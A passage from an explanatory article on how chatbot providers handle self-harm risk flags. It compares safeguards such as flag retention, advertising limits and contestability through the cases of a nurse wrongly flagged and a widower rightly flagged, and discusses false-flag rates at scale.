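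Sealed Mode avoids part of that criticism because a court wouldn't need to decide what each chat was for. Providers could avoid more of it by applying the ban on advertising and the strict access controls to every chat, and reserving the special mode for people who want faster deletion. They would lose revenue and training data by doing so. Christakis acknowledges that his recommendations still need testing.

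### The nurse and the widower

| Safeguard | Nurse, wrongly flagged | Widower, rightly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the flag after the chat | Gets an ordinary answer on Thursday | Loses the benefit of Monday's warning |
| Keep the flag for 30 days | May get a guarded answer on Thursday | The chatbot can connect his two questions |
| Keep flags away from advertising | Sees no ads based on a mistake | Sees no ads that exploit his despair |
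| Require stronger evidence for a flag | Is more likely to avoid one | Is more likely to go unnoticed |
| Let users contest flags | Can explain that she writes novels | Can argue away a correct warning |
| Create a privilege that only users can invoke | Can keep a misleading chat out of court | Can keep a painful chat out of court |

Access controls and keeping flags away from advertisers help both users, because neither person's safety depends on a marketing team seeing the flag. Audits help both by finding false alarms and missed cases, though mostly too late for these two. The users' interests conflict over how much evidence a flag should require and how long the provider should keep it.

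The right balance depends partly on how many users are wrongly flagged, like the nurse, for each one correctly flagged, like the widower. In the earlier example of 800 million users, a small difference in specificity determined whether false flags were rare or far outnumbered correct ones. A 30-day memory is much easier to defend if false flags are rare, and a provider that hasn't measured its specificity doesn't know whether they are.

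A provider can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. On Thursday, the chatbot could tell both users to follow the dose on the packet, mention Monday's question and ask how they are. The nurse would need a few seconds to explain her novel, and the provider could store her explanation beside the flag instead of deleting it. The widower would have another chance to say that he is in danger. If he says that he is also writing a novel, the chatbot may be unable to distinguish him from the nurse.
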